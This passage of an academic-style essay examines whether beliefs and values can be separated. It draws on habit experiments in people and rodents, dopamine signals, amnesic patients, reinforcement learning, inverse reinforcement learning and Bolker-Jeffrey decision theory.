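It is less clear whether the habit is an undivided mixture of fact and value, like the state of Evans's rat, or contains neither. The answer depends on how the habit forms. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes one view, in which a habit stores a single estimate of how rewarding an action has been. That estimate would mix how often food arrived with how good it was. But if repeating an action is enough to create a habit, the habit contains neither fact nor value.

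### Attempts to produce habits in people

People do seem to have habits that don't depend on what they want. In one field experiment, people with a stronger habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of that habit did not predict how much people ate. This fits the idea that the surroundings trigger the action. However, the experimenters did not create the habit, so other differences between people with strong and weak habits might explain the result.

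Creating one has proved difficult. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed keys for snacks on three days kept pressing for a snack they were full of, while people with one day of training pressed less. The study had 31 participants. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five attempts to produce habits by overtraining, including two replications of Tricomi's experiment:

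| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Keys to earn pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Keys to earn snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
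| Keys to earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

All five experiments failed. For example, after the experimenters disconnected one of the shock electrodes, participants' responses to its signal fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the electrode still connected. More practice did not reliably make people less flexible in any of the tasks. The data from the coin and snack experiments were about four times as probable if the length of training made no difference as if it did. The two avoidance experiments were less conclusive.

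A few days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. Participants may also have formed habits but overridden them. In other experiments, people made the habitual response when they had to respond very quickly but chose correctly when they had more time. The result of a devaluation test can therefore depend on how much time someone has to respond, so it shows how an action is controlled on a given occasion rather than a permanent feature of the person.

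Molinero and colleagues tried contingency degradation instead, in three experiments. In one, 50 students practised responding to one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and to another for only 6. Responding earned a reward 60% of the time. Then the experimenters made rewards come 90% of the time when the students did nothing, so responding was wasteful. The students' rate of responding fell from about 0.9 per second to 0.38 for the more practised shape and 0.36 for the other, so the extra practice made almost no difference.

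Some apparent habits may not be habits. Other teams that repeated Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of longer training, but noticed that many participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after just one day. They suggested that the task creates habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) proposed a simpler explanation, that these people still wanted the snack. A participant who is full may press to earn food for later, or because she thinks the experimenter wants a high score. When the team replaced the snacks with money and made one of the rewards cost money, most of their 107 participants stopped responding for it. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The devaluation test only works if the agent has really stopped valuing the outcome, which is hard to establish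 for a person who has several reasons to want it.

One study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, succeeded where the others failed. Participants practised a game on their own phones during everyday life instead of in a laboratory. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. Surprisingly, the most engaged participants, who got the most practice and rewards, were more likely to remain flexible. Repetition may matter less when people still pay attention to what they are doing.

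### Habits made from repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, worked out a mathematical version of the idea that habits come from repetition alone. Their model gives each action a strength *H* in each situation, and updates it whenever the situation occurs:

*H* becomes *H* + α(*a* − *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the agent performed the action and 0 if it did something else, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast habits form. If α is 0.1 and *H* starts at 0, ten repetitions in a row bring *H* to about 0.65, and fifty bring it to more than 0.99. The formula has no term for the action's outcome, so food, money and electric shocks cannot affect *H* directly.

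Rewards still affect habits indirectly, because the model also has a goal-directed part that chooses actions for their expected results. This part makes a simulated rat press the lever for food, and the repeated pressing builds the habit. Early in training, the goal-directed part is mostly in control, so the rat stops pressing when the food loses its value. After enough repetitions, the habit is strong enough to keep the rat pressing. The same mechanism explains why the rat persists when pressing makes no difference to whether food arrives, and why people and animals tend to repeat recent choices even when they gain nothing by it.

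Devaluation experiments with overtrained rats cannot show that this theory is better than the view that habits store past rewards, because an estimate of how much reward pressing has brought would also stay the same while the rat is getting sick elsewhere. A better test varies how often someone performs an action independently of how much reward it brings. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this with people in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. Participants showed stronger habits for responses they had made more often, and this effect was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* likewise found that people's goals influenced their choices less as they repeated those choices.

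### A dopamine signal that does not depend on reward

There is now evidence of a mechanism like this in the brain. Dopamine is a chemical messenger best known for its part in learning from rewards. Some brain cells release more of it when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, and the difference strengthens or weakens whatever the animal just did. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for a different signal, which would measure how unexpected an *action* is. The bracket in Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's formula calculates the same quantity.

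Researchers trained mice to go to one side for water when they heard mostly low tones and to the other when they heard mostly high tones. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps link sounds to movements. Dopamine rose there when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the sensor. This response shrank as the mice learned the task, and was smaller if a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound the time before. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, but did not change significantly when the mice got more or less water than they expected. In the ventral striatum, another part of the region, dopamine changed with the reward as usual.

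Greenstreet and colleagues then released dopamine artificially in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over a session, when the mice heard the same sound again, they became more likely to repeat the choice they had been making during the release. Releasing dopamine when the mice learned the outcome had no such effect. Mice also did not seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation, so they apparently did not find it pleasant or unpleasant. The dopamine signal seems to make an animal more likely to repeat an action without making the animal like it. The groups were small, usually ten mice or fewer, but the recordings, the stimulation and the effects of damaging the region all support this conclusion.

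Repetition alone could not have taught the mice the task. In a computer model, a system that learned only from its own actions kept choosing left and right at random because it had done so before. A system that learned from rewards first had to get most of the choices right. Repetition then sped up learning and made the choices more stable. The mice followed a similar course. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect on beginners, but it increasingly disrupted choices once the mice were getting over 65% right.

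"Value-free" therefore describes the teaching signal rather than the whole history of the habit. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that the mice first made these movements to get water, so one can think of the habit as storing the long-term value of a response. But that concerns how the habit began; once it exists, it contains no information about water that the mouse could use in another way, and the mouse keeps performing it even when it no longer wants water.

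The habit contains a kind of prediction, since the signal depends on how strongly the mouse's brain predicts a particular movement after a particular sound. The same stored strength that predicts the movement also helps to produce it. Millikan suggested that intentions have a similar double role. But the habit's prediction is only about the animal's own behaviour, and it doesn't represent the result as worth having.

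Dopamine release is also not enough to identify values in the brain. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded it in rats learning which neutral signals preceded which others, before any of the signals were linked to food. Dopamine release correlated with errors in these predictions as well as with errors in predicting reward. Similar chemical signals can therefore accompany learning a fact, learning a value and strengthening a habit.

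### Liking someone without remembering why

A habitual action continues after the knowledge and desire that first produced it no longer influence it. Similarly, in amnesia, a preference can outlast the memory of what produced it. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, have great difficulty remembering new events. Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, tested whether such patients could still develop preferences.

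In the first experiment, patients with amnesia heard unfamiliar melodies, then heard them again five minutes later along with new ones. They were much worse than people without amnesia at recognizing the melodies they had heard before, but having heard a melody increased their liking for it just as much. The experimenters had given them no reason to think these melodies were better, so the preference seems to have come from exposure alone.

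The next experiment did give patients reasons to prefer one person over another. They saw photographs of two men with invented life stories that portrayed one as good and the other as bad. About 20 days later, they remembered virtually nothing of the stories, but 78% preferred the good man. They also rated the bad man less favourably, though their ratings were less extreme than those of people without amnesia. Forgetting the stories may therefore have weakened the preference without removing it.

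A result of 78% is weaker evidence when it comes from fewer patients. If there were nine patients, 78% would be seven of them, and nine people choosing by coin toss would do at least that well about 9% of the time. With 18 patients, the chance would be under 2%. The ratings pointed the same way as the choices, which makes the result more convincing, but a small group cannot show accurately how often amnesic patients keep such preferences.

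Tranel and Damasio (1993), in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, studied one patient, whom they called Boswell, with extensive damage on both sides of his brain, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the amygdala, which is important for emotion. He could not learn any new facts or faces. Damasio's book *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) describes the experiment. Over five days, one person was always kind to him, another was neutral, and a third was brusque and gave him a boring test. He then looked at sets of four photographs, each set including one of these people, and had to say whom he would go to for help. He picked the kind person more than 80% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. He picked the neutral person at about the chance rate and the brusque one almost never, although he didn't know any of them.

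If Boswell learned whom to prefer, his case alone is enough to show that this kind of learning does not require the hippocampus or the amygdala. It does not show how common the ability is, or whether a healthy brain learns such preferences in the same way.

The forced choice is less conclusive because Boswell had to pick someone. His answers show that the earlier meetings had affected him, but not that he felt any warmth towards the kind person or would have sought them out himself. They also do not show whether he retained a liking or a piece of information. He may have sensed that this person would be helpful without remembering how he knew, much as most people know that Paris is in France without remembering who told them. Asking him to choose someone to turn away an unwelcome visitor might have helped to tell these apart. If he had picked the brusque person, he would have been using something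 he had learned about them for a new purpose. If he had still picked the kind one, a simple liking would be more likely.

Tranel and Damasio argued that only a patient as severely affected as Boswell could provide a clean demonstration, because anyone with some memory for facts might use it to choose. This is a problem for the experiment with the two photographs. The Korsakoff patients recalled very little, but they could have chosen between the men using even a vague memory that one of them had done something bad.

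## Recovering beliefs and values from behaviour

An experimenter who makes a rat's food unpleasant and counts its lever presses sees only a sample of what the rat would do. Suppose she had a complete rule for what the rat would do, or how likely it would be to take each action, in every situation. Computer scientists call such a rule a policy. It would include every disposition the rat has, tacit or not, so one might expect it to determine what the rat believes and wants.

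We can infer an agent's beliefs and values from its policy only if we make further assumptions. The reasons are easiest to see in artificial learners, because their designers know exactly what the learners store.

### What a learner stores

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step, standing for how much the agent values it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the equation at the centre of the field, which comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value *Q* of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

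*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (average value of the situations that may follow)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average weights each situation by its probability. The rewards belong on the value side of the fact–value distinction, and the probabilities belong on the fact side.

A *model-based* learner stores the rewards and the probabilities separately, and works out *Q* when it has to choose. A *model-free* learner stores only *Q*. The best-known model-free method, Q-learning, adjusts the stored number after every action:

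*Q* becomes *Q* + α(*r* + β × (best *Q* in the next situation) − *Q*)

The number α sets the learning rate. The learner keeps no record of how often an outcome followed the action or how good the outcome was.

Suppose a rat has two levers. The left one delivers a pellet worth 10 half the time, and the right one always delivers sugar water worth 5. Leaving later rewards aside, each lever is worth 5 on average. A model-free rat that has practised with both stores a value of 5 for each, and nothing in it distinguishes a 50% chance of 10 from a certain 5.

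The rat then eats some pellets elsewhere and falls ill, so a pellet is now worth only 2 to it. A model-based rat changes one entry in its list of rewards, calculates that the left lever is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and goes to the right lever next time. A model-free rat has no entry for pellets. It keeps pressing the left lever as often as before, until it has received enough of the less valuable pellets to lower its number for that lever. If α is 0.1, that number falls on average to 4.6 after one press and to about 2.4 after ten.

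Suppose instead that the pellets are just as good, but the left lever begins to jam and delivers a pellet only 10% of the time. The lever is again worth 1, and the model-free rat's number falls on average along the same path. A model-based rat would revise a probability in this case, because the world has changed, and a reward in the other, because its tastes have changed. The model-free rat makes the same revision in both cases.

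There is also an intermediate design, the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each situation in future, and keeps the rewards separately. The idea appears in a formula that Rawat and Rust give for the values of all situations under a fixed policy:

*V* = (*I* − β*E*)⁻¹ *r*

*E* is a table of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and *I* is the table for staying put. The inverse of *I* − β*E* equals *I* + β*E* + β²*E*² + …, which adds up the expected visits one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. A successor representation stores this sum. To find the value of a situation, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each situation by the reward there and adds up the results.

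Imagine a maze in which the left door leads to a junction, with cheese one way and water the other, and the right door leads to a biscuit. A hungry rat with a successor representation has always gone left and turned towards the cheese. If the cheese goes mouldy, the rat lowers the reward it assigns to cheese, and the value of the left door drops at once, as it would for a model-based rat. But if the rat becomes thirsty and no longer wants cheese, its stored visits still lead from the left door to the cheese and never to the water. It will give the left door no value until it has learned to turn towards the water, whereas a model-based rat would immediately see that the door leads there.

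The table *E* of stored visits depends on the agent's policy as well as on the maze. The rat's policy took it to the cheese because it was hungry, so its expectations about where it will go partly reflect what it used to want. The stored visits are therefore not purely factual, even though the rewards are stored separately.

These three rats respond differently to changes, so their policies differ, and an observer who knew everything they would do could tell them apart. But she would still have to interpret their behaviour. She might conclude from the model-free rat's persistence that its knowledge and desires are mixed together. Or she might suppose that its beliefs and desires are separate, and that it believes pellets from the lever are safe and only the ones in the bowl are nasty.

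### Many rewards for one policy

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Economists had used similar methods since the 1980s to estimate what consumers want. Researchers in both fields usually assume that the agent knows how its world works and chooses well.

Even then, many reward functions fit the same policy. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which actions are best. A less obvious change is to pay a walker 3 units whenever she enters a park and charge her 3 whenever she leaves it. As long as she ends her walk at home, the payments cancel, and her best route stays the same. Her walks therefore can't show whether she enjoys arriving in parks and dislikes leaving them, or doesn't care about parks. The general version replaces *r* with

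*r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (average of Φ in the next situation) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is any number attached to situations. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone never narrows the reward function further than this, however much of it one observes in a given environment. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can narrow it, as Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016.

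Mistakes about what the agent knows are more troublesome because they can make a false belief look like a preference. Suppose a commuter drives an extra three miles to avoid a bridge because she wrongly believes it is closed. An analyst who sees on a map that the bridge is open, and assumes the commuter knows this, will conclude that she dislikes bridges. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a reward function can "absorb beliefs" in this way when the analyst's model leaves something out.

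### A rational cook and an anti-rational one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses well. They divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner covers everything that affects how the agent acts on its reward function, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and bad reasoning. An observer who knows the agent's policy π perfectly has to find a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = π.

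Several pairs fit everything that the cook does with her butter sauce:

- She is rational and loves smooth sauce.
- She is anti-rational and loves split sauce. She always does whatever serves her own reward function worst, so she keeps rescuing sauces that she would love to ruin.
- She cares about nothing. Her planner produces the same policy whatever her rewards are, and she simply follows it.

Further observation cannot help, because the observer already knows what the cook would do and say in every situation. If asked, she would say that she loves smooth sauce, but an anti-rational cook who loves split sauce would say the same if telling the truth served her better.

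The proof relies on the fact that, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces that policy. This planner connects the policy to every reward function, so the policy puts no restriction on the reward function. The anti-rational reading comes from reversing both the planner and the reward function. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*, because the two reversals cancel.

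Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the anti-rational cook is about as simple as the rational one, since a program that searches for the worst option need not be longer than one that searches for the best. The cook who cares about nothing is the simplest, or close to it, because her reward function is zero everywhere and her planner just contains the policy. Any other pair also has to contain enough information to generate the policy.

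They also argued that the sensible interpretation of a human takes longer to describe than these alternatives. People are irrational in particular ways, so a full description would have to include the size of each bias. In one experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. A full description of a buyer would have to specify how much of each offer came from the digits and how much from wanting the chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds about their own.

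Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their argument. The human brain is complicated, so the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might have to work much as the person does, with wants and biases in it. Similar reasoning could also be applied to physics. One could describe the universe by treating its whole history as a starting condition and adding laws that do nothing, but few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. However, this objection does not rule out the anti-rational reading, which is about as short as the sensible one however the brain works.

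A better objection to describing the cook as anti-rational is that the love of split sauce this attributes to her is not a desire in Michael Smith's sense, because it disposes her to prevent split sauce rather than bring it about. On his definition, the description is a perverse way to describe a cook who wants smooth sauce. The definition settles which kind of sauce she wants overall, but not the ordinary cases in which people sometimes fail to do what serves their aims. When she serves a grainy sauce on a busy night, her policy alone does not show whether she misjudged the heat or decided the sauce was good enough.

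Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour does not determine some psychological facts. They present this as an instance of Hume's problem, because one cannot derive an "ought" (the human reward function) from an "is" (behaviour). The comparison is misleading, because what the cook values is itself a fact about her. The theorem is therefore a difficulty for the psychological form of the fact–value distinction rather than the inferential one.

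Their planner also contains more than beliefs, but one of their examples involves beliefs directly. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which could be explained by either of two opposite combinations of beliefs and values. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens.

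Armstrong and Mindermann wrote a short program for each version of Alice. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone who read the program could tell which Alice she was, provided that the variable named as her chance of winning stood for that. A brain has no such names, and neither do the tacit states of a chess program that brings its queen out early. In practice, one would watch Alice play other hands, including some in which she had seen Bob's cards, but to learn anything from them, one has to assume that she makes sensible use of what she has seen.

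### What extra assumptions do

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour therefore have to assume something about how people choose. They commonly assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If tea is worth 2 units more than coffee to someone, she will choose tea *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as often, or about 88% of the time. An observer can then infer the difference of 2 from how often she chooses tea. The assumption rules out both the anti-rational cook and the cook who cares about nothing, because a noisily rational agent usually does what it values most.

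The figure of 2 still depends on a choice of scale. Someone twice as erratic, for whom tea is worth 4 units more, would choose tea just as often. Analysts therefore fix the amount of noise by convention, and often also fix the reward for one action, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes this practice and shows how to use it to recover a single reward function. But if people do not choose as the model assumes, that function may not match their actual rewards.

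An analyst who infers values from behaviour can mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose someone has moved house and keeps reaching for where the light switch was in her old one. An analyst who assumes that she is noisily rational, meaning that she does what she prefers apart from random errors, will infer that she likes touching a bare patch of wall, because her error is systematic and doesn't average out.

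One remedy is to model people's errors too. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences along with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still finding out what their options are like, and notes that inference can improve when researchers model a person's uncertainty or learn how far the person falls short of the best choice. These methods make more realistic assumptions about rationality, but researchers must still decide in advance which departures from the best choice count as mistakes.

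Such assumptions are often safe. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to learn how drivers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project could safely assume that drivers want to reach their destinations, and the routes it recommended were 16–24% better by its own measure of quality. People also judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about rationality that they did not get from observation alone.

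In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong compares this with Dennett's view that people attribute beliefs and desires to a system in order to predict it. Armstrong's "preference stance" instead aims to work out what people prefer in order to satisfy those preferences. The difference matters because any pair that fits the policy predicts the cook's behaviour equally well, but a kitchen assistant who mistakenly thought the cook loved split sauce would not help her.

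### Agents that can pursue many goals

Under some conditions, an observer can recover an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough variety of multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment. The model gives the probability *P* that each action in each situation leads to each result. The agent need not store these probabilities separately. An observer can work them out just by giving the agent different goals and seeing what it does.

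The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30% of the time. The observer asks it to press the button ten times and make the door open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. A competent robot will aim for whichever is more likely. When *r* is 2, it should aim for more than two openings (62% likely), and when *r* is 3, it should aim for at most three (65% likely). The observer can infer from this switch that the button opens the door between about 26% and 36% of the time. With a hundred presses, a perfect robot's switch would narrow the range to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

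Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let *n* be the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and let δ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in each recovered probability is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

This is about 0.07 for the button, with goals of 101 steps and a shortfall of up to 10%. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method on agents in random environments with 20 situations and 5 actions. The method recovered good models even though these agents failed completely at some goals, and the average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

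The result does not hold for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect at all its goals, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

The theorem is a mathematical counterpart to Evans's idea that a belief must serve many distinct projects. An agent that succeeds at many different goals must have information about the world that doesn't depend on any one goal, whether or not the agent puts it into words or stores it in a separate place. For example, a cook who could make a sauce smooth, split or on the edge of splitting, as her guests required, would need knowledge of the heat that didn't depend on her love of smooth sauce.

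But the theorem does not show that behaviour reveals both beliefs and values. In these experiments, the observer gives the agent its goals and assumes that it pursues them competently, so she already has the value side and only needs to work out the factual side. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from an environment and a policy. Their method finds the environment from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of these items to recover the third. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer also has two, the policy and the environment, but does not know how well the agent pursues its goals.

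It is hard to give a person or an animal a goal. The cook may accept money to split the sauce and still aim for a texture she can bear to serve. The habit experiments with unwanted snacks suggest that taking a goal away is no easier. To find out whether someone has really adopted a goal, an observer must again infer what she values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does not assume that the observer knows the agent's goals, and treats the agent's rewards as part of its picture of the world. Behaviour then only partly determines that picture, so the observer can at best work out a range of things the agent might do in new circumstances.

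Richens and colleagues do not claim that an agent whose policy contains a model uses that model to plan, or knows what it contains. Their original proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes. They recover how the environment really works, since a competent agent cannot be far wrong about it. Recovering an agent's mistaken beliefs about the environment would instead require assuming that it acts competently given those beliefs.

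### The same problem with propositions

The same ambiguity between beliefs and values arises in a theory that is entirely about propositions, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in *The Logic of Decision* and for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the central theorems. So even if an agent had attitudes to propositions, and not just a policy, which is only a pattern of behaviour, its beliefs and values might not separate cleanly.

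In this theory, an agent assigns each proposition a probability and a value, and prefers the truth of one proposition to that of another if it has the higher value. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the rule that connects them. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, the value of "*A* or *B*" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

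*V*(*A* or *B*) = (*P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*V*(*B*)) / (*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*))

Suppose Ann is going to the beach tomorrow, and it will be either sunny or rainy. She gives each a probability of 0.5, and values sun at 1 and rain at −1. Beth gives sun a probability of 0.75 and rain 0.25, and values them at 2/3 and −2. Beth is more confident of good weather but minds rain twice as much. The expected value of going is zero for both: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 for Ann, and 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 for Beth.

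With only two kinds of weather, this agreement might be a coincidence, so it helps to add some detail. Suppose that on a sunny day the sea may be warm or cold:

| Proposition | Ann's probability | Ann's value | Beth's probability | Beth's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny with a warm sea | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.4375 | 0.86 |
| Sunny | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Sunny with a cold sea | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
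| Sunny or rainy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rainy, or sunny with a cold sea | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5625 | −0.67 |
| Rainy | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Ann and Beth rank all six propositions in the same order. They would do so however finely one divided the possibilities, because a single formula turns Ann's numbers into Beth's:

*P*′ = *P*(1 + *cV*) and *V*′ = *V* / (1 + *cV*), with *c* = 1/2

The product of probability and value is the same for both women. For rain, it is 0.5 × (−1) for Ann and 0.25 × (−2) for Beth. Beth's probabilities are higher than Ann's for propositions that Ann likes and lower for those that Ann dislikes. Both women still rank the propositions in the same order because *V* / (1 + *cV*) rises whenever *V* does, provided that 1 + *cV* is positive.

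Bolker proved that all the alternative representations of the same preferences have a similar form. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restated the theorem for philosophers. In full, the new probabilities and values are

*P*′ = *P*(*cV* + *d*) and *V*′ = (*aV* + *b*) / (*cV* + *d*)

The constants must satisfy *ad* − *bc* > 0 to keep the order from reversing. In addition, *cV* + *d* must be positive for every proposition and equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true. The theorem also assumes that one can always divide a possibility further, as with the warm and cold sea.

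If nothing has a value for Ann above 1.5 or below −1, *c* can lie anywhere between −2/3 and 1 while she keeps the same zero point. Her preferences would then be compatible with any probability of rain between 0 and about 0.83. The formula changes probabilities only for matters the agent cares about, so it does not change the probability of a proposition whose value is zero, such as that a coin on a distant pavement has landed heads.

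New evidence does not help an observer tell the two women apart either, if she sees only their preferences and how the evidence changes them. Suppose both women learn that they will not get sun with a warm sea. Ann's probability of rain rises from 50% to 67%, and Beth's rises from 25% to 44%. Each has revised her beliefs correctly, given the probabilities she started with, and their rankings of the remaining propositions still match.

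### When the division is unique

The split between probability and value is unique in Jeffrey's theory if the agent's values have no upper or lower limit. Broome explains that if *c* is not zero, *cV* + *d* will be negative for some proposition that is good or bad enough, which the theorem does not allow. So *c* has to be zero, and the probabilities cannot change. But it is hard to say what makes preferences unlimited in both directions. Having no best or worst outcome is not enough, and Broome calls the known mathematical condition "intuitively opaque".

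Richer evidence can also make the division between beliefs and values unique, if we assume a particular rule for combining them. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory uses preferences about bets. Suppose we ask Ann whether she would rather win £10 if it rains or £10 if it is sunny. If she has no preference, she presumably considers rain and sun equally likely, while Beth would bet on the sun. *realism and representations in decision theory* notes that Savage's theorem gives a unique set of probabilities for agents who maximize expected value. But if we can change the rule, we can replace every probability *p* with 9*p* + 1 and still account for the same preferences.

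The test with bets also assumes that £10 is worth the same to Ann in any weather. If she would need the money for a taxi in the rain, she might prefer to bet on rain even if she thinks it less likely. Her choice again reveals a product of probability and value, like the number a model-free rat stores. Jeffrey raised a different objection, that such bets require people to imagine impossible arrangements, such as a coin toss that determines the weather. In his own theory, people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

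Beliefs about causes may provide another way to choose between representations. In *probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski draws each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose height is its probability times its value, so the slope is its value. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes both probabilities and values but, within limits, preserves the order of the slopes. Demski imagines a traveller at a fork who has no idea which of two worlds she is in. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right to a pleasant village. After a rotation of 30 degrees, she still prefers to go left, but she now treats going left as evidence that she is in the world with the swamp, which has a probability of about 75% if she goes left.

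That is a strange thing to believe, since her choice of path has nothing to do with which world she is in. An observer could reasonably prefer the representation without such correlations, as one commenter on the essay suggested. The observer would then be assuming something about which beliefs are sensible, much as inverse reinforcement learning requires assumptions about which choices are sensible.

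We can also ask people what they believe. A comment on *subjective naturalism in decision theory* points out that the probabilities become unique if the theory takes as basic both preferences and judgments about which of two things is more likely. Ann could say that she thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and Beth could say that she doesn't. This works well for beliefs that people can state, but a tacit expectation, such as the cook's sense that the sauce is about to split, may involve no judgment of likelihood apart from what she does with the pan.

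### Why minds should have beliefs and values at all

In 2009, Wei Dai asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* why human preferences should divide into beliefs and values. Where the line falls matters because people tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that values cannot. Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that preferences that fit a set of probabilities and a set of values can also be described by two sets of probabilities, and that one can mix these until neither looks more like belief than the other. Dai wondered whether the division might be an accident of human evolution rather than a feature of all rational minds.

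Part of the question is why preferences have enough structure to be divided into beliefs and values. The usual theory requires that what someone wants to happen in one possible world does not depend on what would happen in others. Suppose a coin toss decides which fruit a person gets. Someone who loves surprises might prefer both "apple if heads, orange if tails" and "orange if heads, apple if tails" to getting an apple for sure or an orange for sure. No values assigned to the two fruits alone can represent these preferences when averaged by probability.

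Another question is why people use the division they do when several are possible. A tentative answer in the discussion of Dai's essay is that this division saves work. An agent with two sets of probabilities would have to revise both whenever it learned something, but an agent with probabilities and values has to revise only the probabilities. Judging by the artificial rats, the division may have a related advantage. An animal's hunger and thirst change from hour to hour while the water stays where it is, so an animal that stores information about its needs and its surroundings separately does not have to relearn its way around whenever its needs change.

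These advantages do not require dividing every state into beliefs and values. One commenter argued that a dog that learns not to bark because a hot poker follows has learned a new fact, while its dislike of pain stays the same. Another replied that the dog's brain might only have weakened the connections that lead to barking. That would make the dog less inclined to bark without giving it a belief about pokers or changing what it values.

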